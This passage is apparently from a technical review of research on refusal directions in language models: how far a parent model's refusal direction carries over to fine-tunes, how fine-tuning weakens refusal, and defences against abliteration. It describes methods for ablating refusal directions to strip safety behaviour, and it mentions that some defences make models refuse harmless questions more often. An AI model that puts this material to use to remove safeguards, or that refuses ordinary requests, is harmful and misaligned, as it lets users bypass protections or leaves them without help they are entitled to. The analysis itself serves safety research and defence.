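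Where refusal had weakened, the newly fitted probe recovered 0.67 of the original separation, compared with 0.38 for the frozen probe, so some of the information had moved to directions the frozen probe doesn't measure. A direction extracted from the fine-tune might capture some of this information, which the parent's direction would miss. Where refusal had held, the two probes differed by only 0.08, so borrowing the parent's direction should lose the least information in fine-tunes that still refuse.

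Some of the change has little to do with safety. A frozen probe for whether a request was longer than usual also lost separation at the template's last token, even where refusal had held. Fine-tuning teaches a model new ways to begin its answers, so we would expect activations to change at the token where answers begin. This general change may account for part of the drift that Du, Fan and colleagues measured.

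### How closely the signal follows refusal

For each of the eight parents, every fine-tune with weakened refusal had lower retention at the template's last token than every fine-tune whose refusal had held. Retention tracked the models' behaviour rather than the type of training data. Fine-tuning on GSM8K generally didn't weaken refusal, but in OLMo 2 13B it raised harmful compliance by 23 to 35 points, and those adapters had the lowest retention of all, at 0.20 to 0.23.

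The signal also helps predict which requests a fine-tune will answer. On a scale where 0 is the original model's average for harmless requests and 1 is its average for harmful ones, the median at the template's last token was 0.39 for harmful requests that fine-tunes answered and 0.62 for those they refused. In one Llama fine-tune, the value for a request for tools that scrape email addresses fell from 0.65 to 0.01, and the model answered it. The value for a request about stealing personal information stayed near 1, and the model refused. But the model also refused a third request whose value fell from 0.97 to 0.30, so a low value doesn't guarantee compliance.

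The signal weakens faster than the behaviour changes. In the adapter runs that ended with weakened refusal, median retention had already fallen to 0.50 after 25 of 200 training steps, close to its final 0.45, while harmful compliance had risen by only 9 of its eventual 22 points. This would be expected if the loss of signal caused the loss of refusals, but a third change could also have caused both, one sooner than the other. Cao and colleagues make no causal claim.

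The same retention can correspond to different levels of refusal in different models. Qwen3 32B fine-tunes with weakened refusal had retention of 0.57 to 0.76, while five Gemma 3 12B fine-tunes had retention of only 0.42 to 0.50, even though their harmful compliance had risen by at most 8 points. Retention can be used to rank fine-tunes of the same parent, but a single cutoff for all models would not reliably predict whether a borrowed direction will work.

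### When the later layers stop responding

Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that harmless fine-tuning removes refusals because the late layers stop turning the refusal signal into a refusal, even though the signal survives. Full fine-tuning on just 100 Alpaca examples raised compliance with harmful requests from 6.2% to 75.4% in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and from 7.3% to 63.6% in Qwen2.5 7B Instruct.

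They took a version of Llama with extra safety training and fine-tuned it on the same kind of data. They converted the activations at each layer into word scores, which the model normally does only after its last layer. Then they compared the highest-scoring word that could begin a refusal with the highest-scoring word that could begin a compliant answer. After fine-tuning, the refusal score still rose through the middle and late layers, but the compliance score rose earlier and higher, so the model complied.

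They then tested this by activation patching, which copies an activation from one model into another while both process the same prompt. Let m be the best refusal score minus the best compliance score. The effect of a patch is

effect = (m_patched − m_recipient) / (m_donor − m_recipient)

If the original model has a margin of +4 and the fine-tune has −2, a patch that brings the fine-tune to +1 closes 3 points of the 6-point gap, an effect of 50%. Copying the original model's final-layer activation into the fine-tune restored 96.9% of the margin. Copying the fine-tune's activation into the original made the original favour compliance.

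The 96.9% is less impressive than it sounds because the model converts the final layer's activation into its next word, so copying that activation copies almost the whole decision, whatever caused the two models to differ. Patches at earlier layers had smaller effects. This finding is more useful because it suggests that the fine-tuned late layers fail to turn even an intact signal into a refusal. However, the researchers patched only one token, and the later layers could still draw on the fine-tune's own activations at all the others, which may have weakened the effect of the early patches.

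Cao and colleagues found that the damage begins in earlier layers. Fine-tunes with weakened refusal diverged from the rest at between 30% and 69% of the model's depth, and in five of the eight models the divergence appeared by the halfway point. Both findings could be true, since the signal may shrink in the middle layers and the late layers may also respond less to what remains. In that case, a middle-layer direction could keep a high cosine similarity with the parent's while losing most of its influence.

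Guo and colleagues also found that refusals are easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought harmful compliance back to 0% after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and 50 were enough after fine-tuning on 5,000. Making the reply start with an apology also lowered compliance, in one model from 59.6% to 2.1%. The quick relearning is stronger evidence that the signal survived, since a reply that opens with "I'm sorry" will naturally continue as a refusal. The relearning also means that a few refusals in a hobbyist's training data could greatly change how often a fine-tune refuses.

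The training method also affects how much refusal remains, so two community models built on the same data can differ widely. When the researchers trained an adapter on 100 Alpaca examples instead of changing all of Llama's weights, harmful compliance fell slightly, to 2.4%. With 5,000 examples, it rose to 44.8%.

Fine-tuning on harmful examples seems to do similar damage. In a frozen-probe test that Cao and colleagues describe in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026), the ranking of requests at the template's last token largely survived, but the original threshold failed. In the same study, fine-tuning changed the weights 2.1 to 2.5 times as much along the refusal direction as along a random one. Steering Llama's activations restored refusal to 37% at best, compared with 92% before fine-tuning. This is some evidence that fine-tuning does more than weaken the signal.

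### Removing a model's own direction can fail

A direction that is readable and tracks refusal may not control it, even in the model it came from. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) extracted refusal directions from five official chat models and removed each from its own model. They used a language model to judge refusal on harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law.

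| Model | Refusals, unedited | Own direction removed | Side effect on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Command R 7B | 68% | 33% | 0.04 |
| Mistral 7B | 49% | 33% | 0.25 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 71% | 59% | 0.28 |
| Qwen3 14B | 78% | 94% | 1.59 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 66% | 100% | 11.34 |

Removing the direction made Qwen and Gemma refuse more. Removing a random direction changed refusal by at most about two points in any of the five models, so the effects do depend on the direction. (For Gemma, the refusal figure comes from a modified edit that first takes the model's average activation out of the direction. The plain edit produced mostly garbled text.)

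The last column probably explains much of this. It shows how much the plain edit shifts the model's next-word probabilities on ordinary requests, and Arditi and colleagues accept a direction only if this figure is below 0.1. Only Command R's direction passes, and it also gives the largest drop in refusals. Gupta and colleagues chose the layer with the largest gap between harmful and harmless prompts, which was always 81% to 84% of the way through the model. In Qwen and Llama, other layers passed the check, but they didn't use those layers for the edit. In Mistral and Gemma, none of the layers they considered passed.

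The experiment shows that the largest gap can be a poor predictor of control, but Qwen and Gemma may still have a direction that controls refusal.

The study mainly examines whether models that refuse requests in chat also refuse to carry them out with software tools. It gives a clear example of a refusal direction that predicts behavior without controlling it much. In all five models, lower activation along the direction predicted unsafe tool use. But raising the activation to its level in the matching chat prompt prevented only 13% to 34% of unsafe tool calls in four of the models. In Gemma, the fifth, it prevented 90%, almost entirely by stopping the model from using any tool.

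How much the direction controls refusal can also differ between closely related checkpoints. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) compared successive training stages of OLMo, the Allen Institute's open model. After supervised fine-tuning, the model's refusal direction was already closely aligned with the final version's, and the model refused nearly all of the harmful test prompts. Yet removing the direction reduced refusals much less at this stage than later. The stages differ in several ways, so the comparison can't show which part of the later training made the direction more important.

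The Allen Institute's Tulu 3 8B SFT, which is at the same stage of training, also kept most of its refusals after its own refusal direction was removed. But when Du and colleagues added that direction on harmless prompts, it refused all of them. The direction is therefore enough to cause a refusal, but most of Tulu's refusals don't depend on it. Two models from one lab are too few to show whether this is common after supervised fine-tuning, but if it is, some community siblings trained only on example answers will resist abliteration wherever the direction comes from.

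### Direct tests of a parent's direction

*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (Abbas, Petrova and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published test of using a parent model's refusal direction on its fine-tunes. The researchers trained two adapters on Llama 2 7B Chat to make it more robust, one by disturbing the token embeddings during training and the other by disturbing the residual stream at the fourth layer. They then extracted a direction at layer 14 from the original model and from each adapted version, and removed each direction from the model it came from and from some of the others. The table shows how often each edited model still refused across 520 harmful requests.

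| Model | Own direction removed | Parent's direction removed | Residual-stream child's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat (the parent) | 20.4% | same as own | 10.8% |
| Child trained with disturbed embeddings | 38.1% | 24.0% | 13.7% |
| Child trained with a disturbed residual stream | 16.9% | 25.8% | same as own |

Both children still refused about a quarter of requests after being edited using the parent's direction. Abbas and colleagues don't report how often the models refused before the edit. If they refused nearly everything, which would be normal for Llama 2 Chat, the edit removed roughly three quarters of their refusals.

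The parent's direction worked better than the child's own in the first child and worse in the second, and the 95% confidence intervals don't overlap in either case. The second child's direction was the most effective in all three models, including the parent, so a model's own direction is not always the best one for it. Each direction is an estimate, here from only 100 pairs of prompts at one fixed layer, and another model may happen to provide a better one.

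Abbas and colleagues suggest that disturbing the residual stream concentrates refusal in fewer directions, which makes a single direction more effective. They also conclude that this child is more vulnerable to its own direction than the parent is, but the evidence is weak because the difference between 16.9% and 20.4% is within the margin of error. A more important limitation for borrowing is that both children went through training meant to strengthen the model. This is very different from the training behind a role-play fine-tune or a merge, which may have weakened refusals unintentionally. The study also has no random direction as a control.

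A random direction would be especially useful as a control in small models. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) found that removing random directions from Qwen3 1.7B raised harmful compliance from 22% to 45%, while removing up to ten from Qwen3 8B and 14B didn't change the refusal rate. This strengthens the doubt about Du and colleagues' result for Qwen 1.5 0.5B, where the base model's direction removed most refusals.

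There is also some evidence that directions from earlier in training stay effective. *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) added directions found at different stages of its own training method to the final models on harmless prompts. In each of three models, four to six of the directions made the model refuse more than 20% of the prompts, and two or three made it refuse more than 90%. But as the Tulu results show, removing a direction may not stop refusals even if adding it causes them.

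*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) compares a model's own refusal direction, a borrowed one and a random control in the same target, but the two models in each pair are unrelated. In one experiment, the researchers used a map fitted between two models' activations to transfer a refusal direction into Falcon-Mamba, which has a different architecture from the source model. Removing the borrowed direction made 44.0% of attacks succeed, compared with 41.5% for Falcon-Mamba's own direction, and both rates were far higher than with the random control. The experiment shows that the comparison is practical, but not what happens when someone copies a direction unchanged into a fine-tune, as hobbyists do.

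No published study appears to have compared the effects of removing the instruct model's refusal direction, the fine-tune's own refusal direction and a random direction from the same community fine-tune. Apart from developers' own reports, the evidence that the instruct model's direction works in these fine-tunes is therefore indirect.

### When little refusal is left

Fine-tuning may leave little refusal for an edit to remove. In experiments by Cao and colleagues on seven main chat models, all 21 adapters trained on Alpaca weakened refusal, as did 18 of the 21 trained on Dolly and 15 of the 21 trained on Code-Alpaca. Full fine-tuning weakened refusal more. The original Llama 3.1 8B Instruct complied with 0.7% of harmful requests, while its nine full fine-tunes complied with 53.5% to 84.4%.

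Suppose a hobbyist takes the fine-tune that already complies 84.4% of the time, removes Meta's refusal direction, and measures 86% compliance. The edit added 1.6 points, which could be noise, and even a perfect edit could add only 15.6. Comparing the result with the official model instead of the unedited fine-tune would make the gain look like 85 points.

An estimate from a similar fine-tune can't safely replace testing the actual model before the edit. Even with the same parent and dataset, changing only the random seed changed harmful compliance by a median of 5 points and by up to 26.

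A fine-tune's own refusal direction may also be a poor comparison when few refusals remain. Gupta and colleagues found cosines of only 0.69 to 0.86, even in the original chat models, between the usual difference-of-means direction and one based on which harmful requests the model refused. In a fine-tune that hardly refuses, the usual direction may mostly capture the subject of the requests. The parent's direction could then be a better guide to the remaining refusals, although nobody seems to have tested this.

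A fine-tune that kept its refusals would make a much better test. The six Llama adapters trained on GSM8K and MedQA complied with only 0.3% to 1.4% of harmful requests, so nearly all of the refusal is still there to remove. Their retention at the template's last token was 0.89 to 1.02, so the parent's signal is almost unchanged. If a parent's direction works on fine-tunes at all, Meta's direction should work about as well on these models as the adapters' own directions.

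## Models whose refusal does not rest on one direction

Removing the official model's refusal direction from a derivative can also fail because the derivative's refusal doesn't depend on a single direction, as the official model's does. Fairly light fine-tuning can cause this. Removing the derivative's own direction may then fail too, so even a high cosine between the two directions doesn't reliably predict what the edit will do.

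### One sufficient direction or two

A refusal subspace consists of every combination of several directions that affect refusal. *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) works with subspaces of this kind, built from k directions in a model's activations, and treats the usual difference of means as the special case k = 1. To ablate a whole subspace, one describes it with vectors q₁ to q_k that have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and removes the component along each:

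x' = x − q₁(q₁·x) − … − q_k(q_k·x)

Suppose a model's activations have two coordinates, with harmless requests at (0, 0) and a harmful request at (6, 5). If the later layers produce a refusal whenever either coordinate is above 2, each direction is sufficient for refusal. Removing the direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 5), and removing (0, 1) instead leaves (6, 0), so the model still refuses in both cases. Removing both directions leaves (0, 0), and the model no longer refuses.

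Now suppose the later layers refuse when the two coordinates add up to more than 7. Removing either direction leaves a total of 5 or 6, so the model complies. Both models spread the refusal signal over two directions, but only the first still refuses after one of them is removed.

If an official model uses only the first of two coordinates to refuse, its refusal direction is (1, 0). A fine-tune that has learned to refuse on either coordinate also uses that direction, but it will keep refusing through the second coordinate after someone removes (1, 0).

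A difference of means extracted from the derivative itself would point along (6, 5) and remove both coordinates of this request. But it can fail when harmful requests differ from each other. For example, if malware requests have the activation (6, 0) and harassment requests have (0, 6), their average is (3, 3), so r is about (0.71, 0.71). Removing r changes the two activations to (3, −3) and (−3, 3). The harmful and harmless averages are now identical, but every harmful request still has a coordinate above 2.

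### Many directions affect refusal, but removing one is often enough

Real models have more than one direction that affects refusal. *Minionese* describes work by Wollschläger and colleagues (2025), who found cones of directions that can each control refusal. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, extracted a direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal, from hate speech to questions too incomplete to answer. In Gemma 2 9B, the cosines between these directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were nearly at right angles.

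Despite these angles, adding any of the eleven directions made the models refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the refusals differed mainly in style. Removing a direction was more selective. Without the safety direction, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests but still refused roughly 30% to 50% of requests that were incomplete, beyond their abilities, or assumed they have a body. Removing a direction averaged over all eleven kinds suppressed refusal much more broadly.

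This matters when counting the refusals that remain after an edit. A fine-tune that still declines to describe its childhood hasn't necessarily kept any safety training, and a test set with many such requests would make a safety direction taken from another model seem less effective than it is.

Refusals of harmless requests may be harder to capture with one direction. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that accounting for 80% of the variation in activations takes more dimensions for these refusals than for refusals of harmful requests. But much of that variation may have no influence on whether the model refuses.

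Young makes the same point about this research in general: finding several dimensions in the representation doesn't prove that an editor has to remove several directions. If removing one direction fails, that is also weak evidence for a second refusal direction, because later layers may have compensated for the missing component, an effect researchers call self-repair.

### Close relatives that refuse differently

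An informal comparison of seven small chat models suggested that refusal depends on a single direction in only some of them. Removing the best single direction brought compliance with harmful requests to about 90% in Qwen 1.8B Chat and 80% in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but only 21% in Llama 3.2 1B Instruct. Removing four directions together raised the 1B Llama's compliance to 36%. In Qwen, directions from the later layers were nearly the same, while in the 1B Llama the direction changed from layer to layer. Meta pruned the 1B model from Llama 3.1 8B, so if this is right, refusal can be structured differently in two fairly closely related models.

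A more careful measurement makes the contrast look smaller. *INSEP* (Brugere, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing a single direction from the same 1B model raised the average harmfulness of its replies from 0.08 to 0.54, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate test, the score ranged from 0.29 to 0.76, depending on which of the last five prompt tokens the direction came from. The informal comparison used only the last token. It also paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one on the same topic, and Young cites a study in which topic-matched prompts gave no working refusal direction.

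Still, the same prompts and token worked well for Qwen. Most likely, one direction can remove much of the refusal in Llama 3.2 1B, but a good one is harder to find. Removing more directions doesn't always work better. In Qwen2.5 7B, Brugere and colleagues got a harmfulness score of 0.80 by removing one direction and 0.20 with a method that removes several.

Sibling models can also differ in which parts of the network most affect refusal. Nguyen and colleagues trained three versions of Llama 3.1 8B. A single attention head had the largest effect in the version that imitated good answers, and an MLP near the end of the network had the largest effect in the version that reasoned about safety first. In the version trained on pairs of answers, the effect was spread over many MLPs. The gap between harmful and harmless activations also grew gradually through the layers of the reasoning version,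 but peaked in the middle or later layers of the other two. A direction from one layer of an official model may therefore capture less of the refusal mechanism in a sibling that learned to reason first, though Nguyen and colleagues didn't test this by ablating a direction.

### Training models to explain their refusals

The wording of refusals in the training data can make a large difference. Most chat models decline with a short stock phrase. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this concentrates refusal in one direction. They used GPT-4o to write longer refusals for 4,289 harmful prompts. Each refusal gives a neutral overview of the topic, then declines, then explains the ethical reason. They fine-tuned three official chat models on a mix of these and 5,711 ordinary instructions.

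The researchers then extracted new directions from each of the original and fine-tuned models. From each model, they removed the direction whose absence reduced refusals most while keeping at least 70% of replies coherent. They tested all the models on 550 harmful questions.

| Model | Refusals, unedited | Refusals, own direction removed | Coherent replies, own direction removed | MMLU, unedited | MMLU, own direction removed |
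|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 100% | 20.7% | 100% | 47.5 | 46.8 |
| The same, extended refusals | 100% | 92.7% | 89.1% | 46.4 | 41.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100% | 65.6 | 64.0 |
| The same, extended refusals | 100% | 90.9% | 98.7% | 65.0 | 64.5 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B Instruct | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100% | 60.9 | 59.6 |
| The same, extended refusals | 100% | 96.7% | 96.2% | 59.6 | 54.4 |

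The fine-tuned models start from official chat models, and 10,000 examples is a modest amount of training. Refusal in a fine-tune can therefore stop depending on one direction even when the model has changed little from the original.

The refusal rates probably overstate somewhat how well the method works. The judge sorted replies into safe and unsafe, so it would count a harmless overview as a refusal even if the reply never refused. A second classifier gave similar rates of 89% to 95%, but it also judged safety rather than refusal.

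The fine-tuning alone lowered MMLU scores by about one point and made the models slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. The edit then damaged these models more than the original ones, especially Llama 2 and the smaller Qwen. Abu Shairah and colleagues take this as a sign that refusal has become entangled with general abilities. They also warn that longer refusals may annoy users, and they didn't measure how often the models refuse harmless requests.

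They explain this by saying that longer refusals spread the signal over many dimensions. They report that the edit reduced the distance between average harmful and harmless activations by 29 to 34 units in the original models, but by only 8 to 14 in the fine-tuned ones. However, after the edit, the fine-tuned Llama had a smaller distance (61) than the original Llama (83) and still refused more than four times as often, so distance can't be the whole explanation. Timing may also matter, because a reply that opens with a neutral overview begins much like a helpful answer, so the model may not have to settle on a refusal before its first word.

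The researchers tested only one kind of edit, on models of at most 7 billion parameters, and did not compare their method with other defences. They took every direction from the model they were editing, so it is unknown how the original chat model's direction would affect these fine-tunes.

### Training spare directions on purpose

*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* describes a training method meant to create the spare directions deliberately. The name comes from safety systems that deny access when part of them fails. In each of ten rounds, the researchers find a direction that controls refusal in the current model. They then train the model to refuse harmful requests with that direction and all earlier ones removed from its activations, so it has to learn another way to refuse. For harmless requests, they leave the activations alone and penalise any departure from the original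 model's answers.

In the fully trained version of Llama 3 8B, removing all ten directions at once raised harmful compliance from 0% to only 1%. In a comparison model, each round of training removed only the newest direction. This model also ended up with several directions that could cause refusals when added, so adding directions would not have distinguished the two models. But removing its directions one after another raised harmful compliance from 0% to 97%. The comparison model resembles the earlier example in which the two coordinates add up, and the fully trained one resembles the example with a spare.

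This experiment also tested a borrowed direction, because the researchers found the first of the ten directions in the official chat model, before any of their own training. Removing all ten from the finished model had almost no effect. Removing a new difference-of-means direction, computed from the finished model, worked no better. Harmful compliance was 0% afterward, compared with 92% for the official model after the same edit. Removing the original model's direction can therefore have almost no effect on a fine-tune, though here the researchers trained the fine-tune specifically to withstand that removal.

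At the end of training, eight of the ten directions in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B, and seven in Gemma 2 9B, were still more active on harmful requests than on harmless ones, but only about half of the ten could cause refusals when added. In Llama, the last five directions had cosines near zero with the model's activations. The researchers suggest that after later rounds the model may encode refusal in a nonlinear way that no direction captures. That would fit the main result, because a model that refuses without any of the ten directions must be relying on something else.

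The method lowered general test scores by less than a point in all five models, but it made some models more cautious. On 50 harmless questions that sound harmful, compliance fell from 72% to 46% in Llama 2 7B and from 100% to 76% in Gemma 2 9B, but only from 98% to 92% in Llama 3 8B. The researchers haven't tested models trained to reason before answering. It's also unclear whether the spare directions would survive ordinary fine-tuning by other people, which would matter if a company released an official model trained this way.

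### Making the direction harder to find

Other defences try to weaken the signal an editor uses to estimate the refusal direction. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (Truong, 2026) replaces the activations that lead to refusal with random stand-ins and adjusts the matrices that take them as input to keep behaviour roughly the same. After abliteration, the refusal score was 2.2 points higher than without the defence in Llama 3 8B and 14.7 points higher in Gemma 2 9B, with a greater loss of other abilities in Gemma.

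Brugere and colleagues train an adapter to make the activations for harmful and harmless requests overlap along the difference-of-means direction while preserving the model's original answers. In Llama 3.2 1B, removing that direction from the protected model gave a harmfulness score of 0.03 instead of 0.54. A different direction still separated the two kinds of request almost perfectly, but removing it gave a score of only 0.04, so this is another case of a direction that distinguishes the requests without controlling refusal.

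They also compared seven defences on eight models and found that a model can score low on harmfulness because it is broken. With Truong's method, Qwen2.5 7B scored only 0.04 after the standard edit, but just 54% of its replies were coherent. In their overall ranking, which combines safety with reply quality, every defence except their own did worse than no defence on at least one model. They designed both the ranking and the winning method, so an independent comparison would be useful. Even so, low harmfulness scores can mislead, and a community fine-tune that seems to resist a borrowed direction may also be broken.

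### Persona and role-play models

Many community fine-tunes teach a model to play characters, and a change of persona can affect refusal without changing the refusal direction. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* studied this in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. It derived a direction for a compliant persona by comparing activations under instructions to be compliant with activations under opposite instructions. Adding this direction lowered refusals from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen.

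Steering made Llama refuse less often, but many of its replies were not useful. The researchers classified 56% of the steered replies as degenerate, meaning largely incoherent, and 42% as real compliance. In Qwen, compliance rose from 5% to 30%.

The small cosines reported earlier indicate that the persona direction isn't simply the refusal direction reversed. Adding the refusal direction at an earlier layer didn't restore refusals, but adding it at later layers restored some in Llama and nearly all in Qwen. The researchers conclude that the model still computes the refusal signal, but that the persona controls whether the late layers act on it.

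Removing the persona direction restored Llama's refusals to 96.8%, but this headline result is weaker evidence than it looks. The direction was removed at the same layer where it had just been added, which mostly undoes the intervention. Removing it two layers later is a better test. That restored refusals to 85.9%, while removing a random direction there left them at 1.6%. Qwen showed the same pattern, with refusals at 75.7% after removing the persona direction and 32.3% after removing a random one.

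The study steered official models and didn't test any role-play fine-tunes, so applying its findings to them is an inference. If role-play training makes a model's default persona more compliant, the model may refuse little even though its refusal direction still closely matches the official one. Removing the official direction would then appear to work even though the model rarely refused beforehand. The amount of refusal could also depend on the character in the system prompt. A fair test would use the same character before and after the edit, and preferably repeat the comparison with other characters.

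### Keeping the direction fixed

Research on drift and on spare directions suggests different methods of protecting refusals, and the first method may have a side effect. The penalty that Du, Fan and colleagues used during honest fine-tuning preserved many refusals and kept the refusal direction closer to the parent's. A direction borrowed from the parent would presumably fit such a fine-tune better, although no one appears to have tested this.

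If the penalty raised the cosine between the parent's and child's refusal directions from 0.73 to 0.95, then by the formula in the section on angles, removing the parent's direction would leave about 10% of the gap along the child's own direction instead of 47%. If everyone who fine-tuned an official model used the penalty, a single edit might work on much of the family.

This is probably not a good reason to let the direction drift. Someone with a derivative's weights can usually extract its own direction with little compute, so a poor fit with the parent's direction offers little protection. Drift also comes with a loss of refusals for every user of the fine-tune, including those who never wanted an edited model. The penalty would mainly save an editor the work of extracting a new direction.

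In principle, a developer could avoid the conflict by training spare refusal directions into the official model and asking fine-tuners to use a penalty that keeps all of them from changing. Refusals might then survive ordinary fine-tuning without depending on any single direction that others could reuse. But the penalty and the spare directions come from separate experiments, and constraining ten directions leaves a model less freedom to learn a new task than constraining one.

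## What successful transfer would show about shared safety geometry

Suppose that a well-controlled test showed Meta's refusal direction removing most refusals from a wide range of Llama fine-tunes. Many people would take this to mean that the whole family represents safety in the same way. That conclusion rests on three premises:

1. Removing the instruct model's direction lowers refusal in its relatives.
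2. The edit works by removing the same internal variable that it removes in the instruct model.
3. The relatives share that variable because they represent safety alike.

The first premise is about behaviour, and the comparisons described earlier can settle it for any particular model. It probably holds for closely related models. In the study by Abbas and colleagues, two models derived from Llama 2 refused only about a quarter of harmful requests after Llama 2's refusal direction was removed from them. The other two premises are harder to test, because many things can make a model stop refusing or make two models resemble each other.

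### Whether the edit removes the same variable

A model that has stopped refusing may have lost something much more general, so the stricter control described earlier is needed here. It applies an unrelated edit that disturbs the model as much as removing r does. Suppose removing r lowers refusals by 80 points. If the unrelated edit lowers them by 5 points, most of the effect is specific to r. If it lowers them by 60, most of the effect is general damage.

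*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) shows how much the control can matter. Emergent misalignment is bad behaviour in unrelated contexts after training on a narrow set of harmful examples. Syed fine-tuned four small chat models from different families on insecure code, and they began to put code into replies to ordinary questions. Subtracting a model's own direction for this behaviour cut the number of such replies by 21 to 51 out of 115. In three of the four models, random directions of the same length did far less.

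Syed then used a fitted map to transfer the directions from one family to another. In six of twelve pairs the mapped direction cut the count by 13 to 46, which would have looked like successful transfer if random and orthogonal directions of the same length had not done about as well. The targets in those pairs were the same three models in which random directions had little effect earlier. The vectors were probably longer this time, and a large enough shift in any direction changes what a model writes.

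An effect can also be specific to r and still have little to do with safety. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) finds that refusals for safety and refusals for lack of knowledge shift a model's activations in a substantially shared direction. A classifier trained on the safety refusals also carries over to the knowledge refusals better than the reverse. These results come from classifiers rather than edits, but they suggest that r may track whether the model is about to decline more than whether the request is dangerous. If so, successful transfer would show that related models decline in the same way, but it would reveal much less about how they represent danger.

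### Inheritance and convergence

A community fine-tune starts with all of the instruct model's weights. If fine-tuning on medical questions barely changes the weights behind refusal, Meta's refusal direction keeps working, as it does in a quantised copy, because those weights are nearly the same. Successful transfer would then show that the representation persists through fine-tuning, which is useful to know. But only one training process built that representation, and evidence of convergence requires separate training processes that arrive at the same result.

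The same problem arises in research on emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews an experiment in which removing one direction lowered a model's misaligned replies from 17% to 0.25%. Removing the same direction also eliminated 90% and 78% of the misalignment in two models trained on other data. This apparent convergence occurred among light fine-tunes of one released checkpoint, and the paper concludes that what converged was "a set of updates to a common starting point".

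Removing a direction can have different effects depending on which fine-tune it came from, even when the fine-tunes share a checkpoint. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes two fine-tunes of Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct, one trained on insecure code and the other on bad medical advice. Removing the medical model's own misalignment direction made it behave better, but removing the code model's direction from it made it behave worse.

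Shared location is even weaker evidence. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranks the attention heads that contribute most to misalignment in three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5 3B Instruct. Three of the top five heads are at the same locations in every fine-tune, but the study treats it as a separate question whether they have the same function.

### Siblings that learned to refuse separately

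Sibling models are a better test of convergence because each learned separately to refuse. The best evidence for convergence within a family is still the experiment by Du and colleagues. Tulu's refusal direction removed many of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's refusals, while the base model's direction removed almost none.

There is a duller explanation, which is that both models learned to open their refusals with the same words. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* works out what happens when training teaches a model to start a refusal with a particular word, such as "I". Let w_k be the vector that the model uses to score word k, and p_k the probability that it currently gives that word. Lowering the training error pushes the final activation along

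w_I − (p₁w₁ + p₂w₂ + …)

Training a model to open a refusal with "I" pushes its final hidden state toward the vector for "I" and away from the vectors for the words it currently predicts. Sibling models start with identical weights, so their word vectors and predictions are the same at first. If both training sets open refusals with "I", the first pushes on a given request are the same, regardless of what else the training sets contain about harm.

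The paper measures the variety of openings as 1 divided by the share of the most common one. If 90% of refusals start with the same word, the result is 1.1, and the pushes are concentrated. If ten openings are equally common, the result is 10, and the pushes can spread out. In a small OLMo model, the predicted changes partly matched the actual refusal direction, and training on more varied openings made refusal harder to remove with one direction.

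This evidence comes from one model with a billion parameters, and the match was incomplete. But Du and colleagues found stock phrases in nearly all of Llama's and Tulu's replies to harmful requests, so both models rely on them. Training two models from the same family on the same harmful requests, but with completely different refusal wording, would be a good way to separate a shared representation of harm from shared apology phrasing.

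Other siblings have converged much less. Nguyen and colleagues trained three siblings on heavily overlapping data but in different ways, and the models' refusal directions and behaviour both diverged. In Gemma 2 9B, harmful requests, mostly phrased as jailbreaks, succeeded 31.0% of the time against the version trained to imitate good answers, 7.9% against the one that reasoned first, and 0.0% against the one trained on pairs of answers.

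Similar behaviour isn't strong evidence of similar internals. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compares six versions of a model that differ only in the last part of pretraining. After supervised fine-tuning, they refused at about the same rate. The same preference training then made their refusal rates diverge, so the models still had differences from pretraining that their earlier refusal rates didn't reveal.

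### Recognising harm and turning it into a refusal

The third premise conflates two things that models could share: a representation of which requests are harmful, and a way of turning that representation into a refusal. Pretraining could supply the representation, because people write differently about poisoning someone than about baking, and tracking the difference helps a model predict text. The way of refusing depends much more on what the developer does after pretraining.

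The frozen-probe results described earlier support the distinction. *HARC* (2026) also reports that the harmfulness and refusal directions diverge in certain layers, mostly late ones in Llama 3.1 8B, and that the same structure appears in five model families.

*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* reports an even clearer case in Codestral-Mamba, a code-writing model that rarely refuses. A classifier could still perfectly separate harmful from harmless requests using the model's activations. When the researchers amplified the corresponding direction, the model's output broke down before it refused.

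A classifier that transfers between two models is evidence only that both represent harm in a similar way. Ablation also tests whether they turn harm into refusal in a similar way, but it doesn't fully separate the two. The usual refusal direction is the difference between activations on harmful and harmless prompts, so it may contain both a harm signal and a refusal signal. If ablating a borrowed direction erases the target model's harm signal, the model will stop refusing even if it turns harm into refusal in an entirely different way from the source model.

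### Why directions at right angles can still correspond

Models from separate families share no weights, so inherited weights can't explain a successful transfer between them. But their refusal directions have a cosine similarity near zero, so researchers usually learn a map from one model's activations to the other's.

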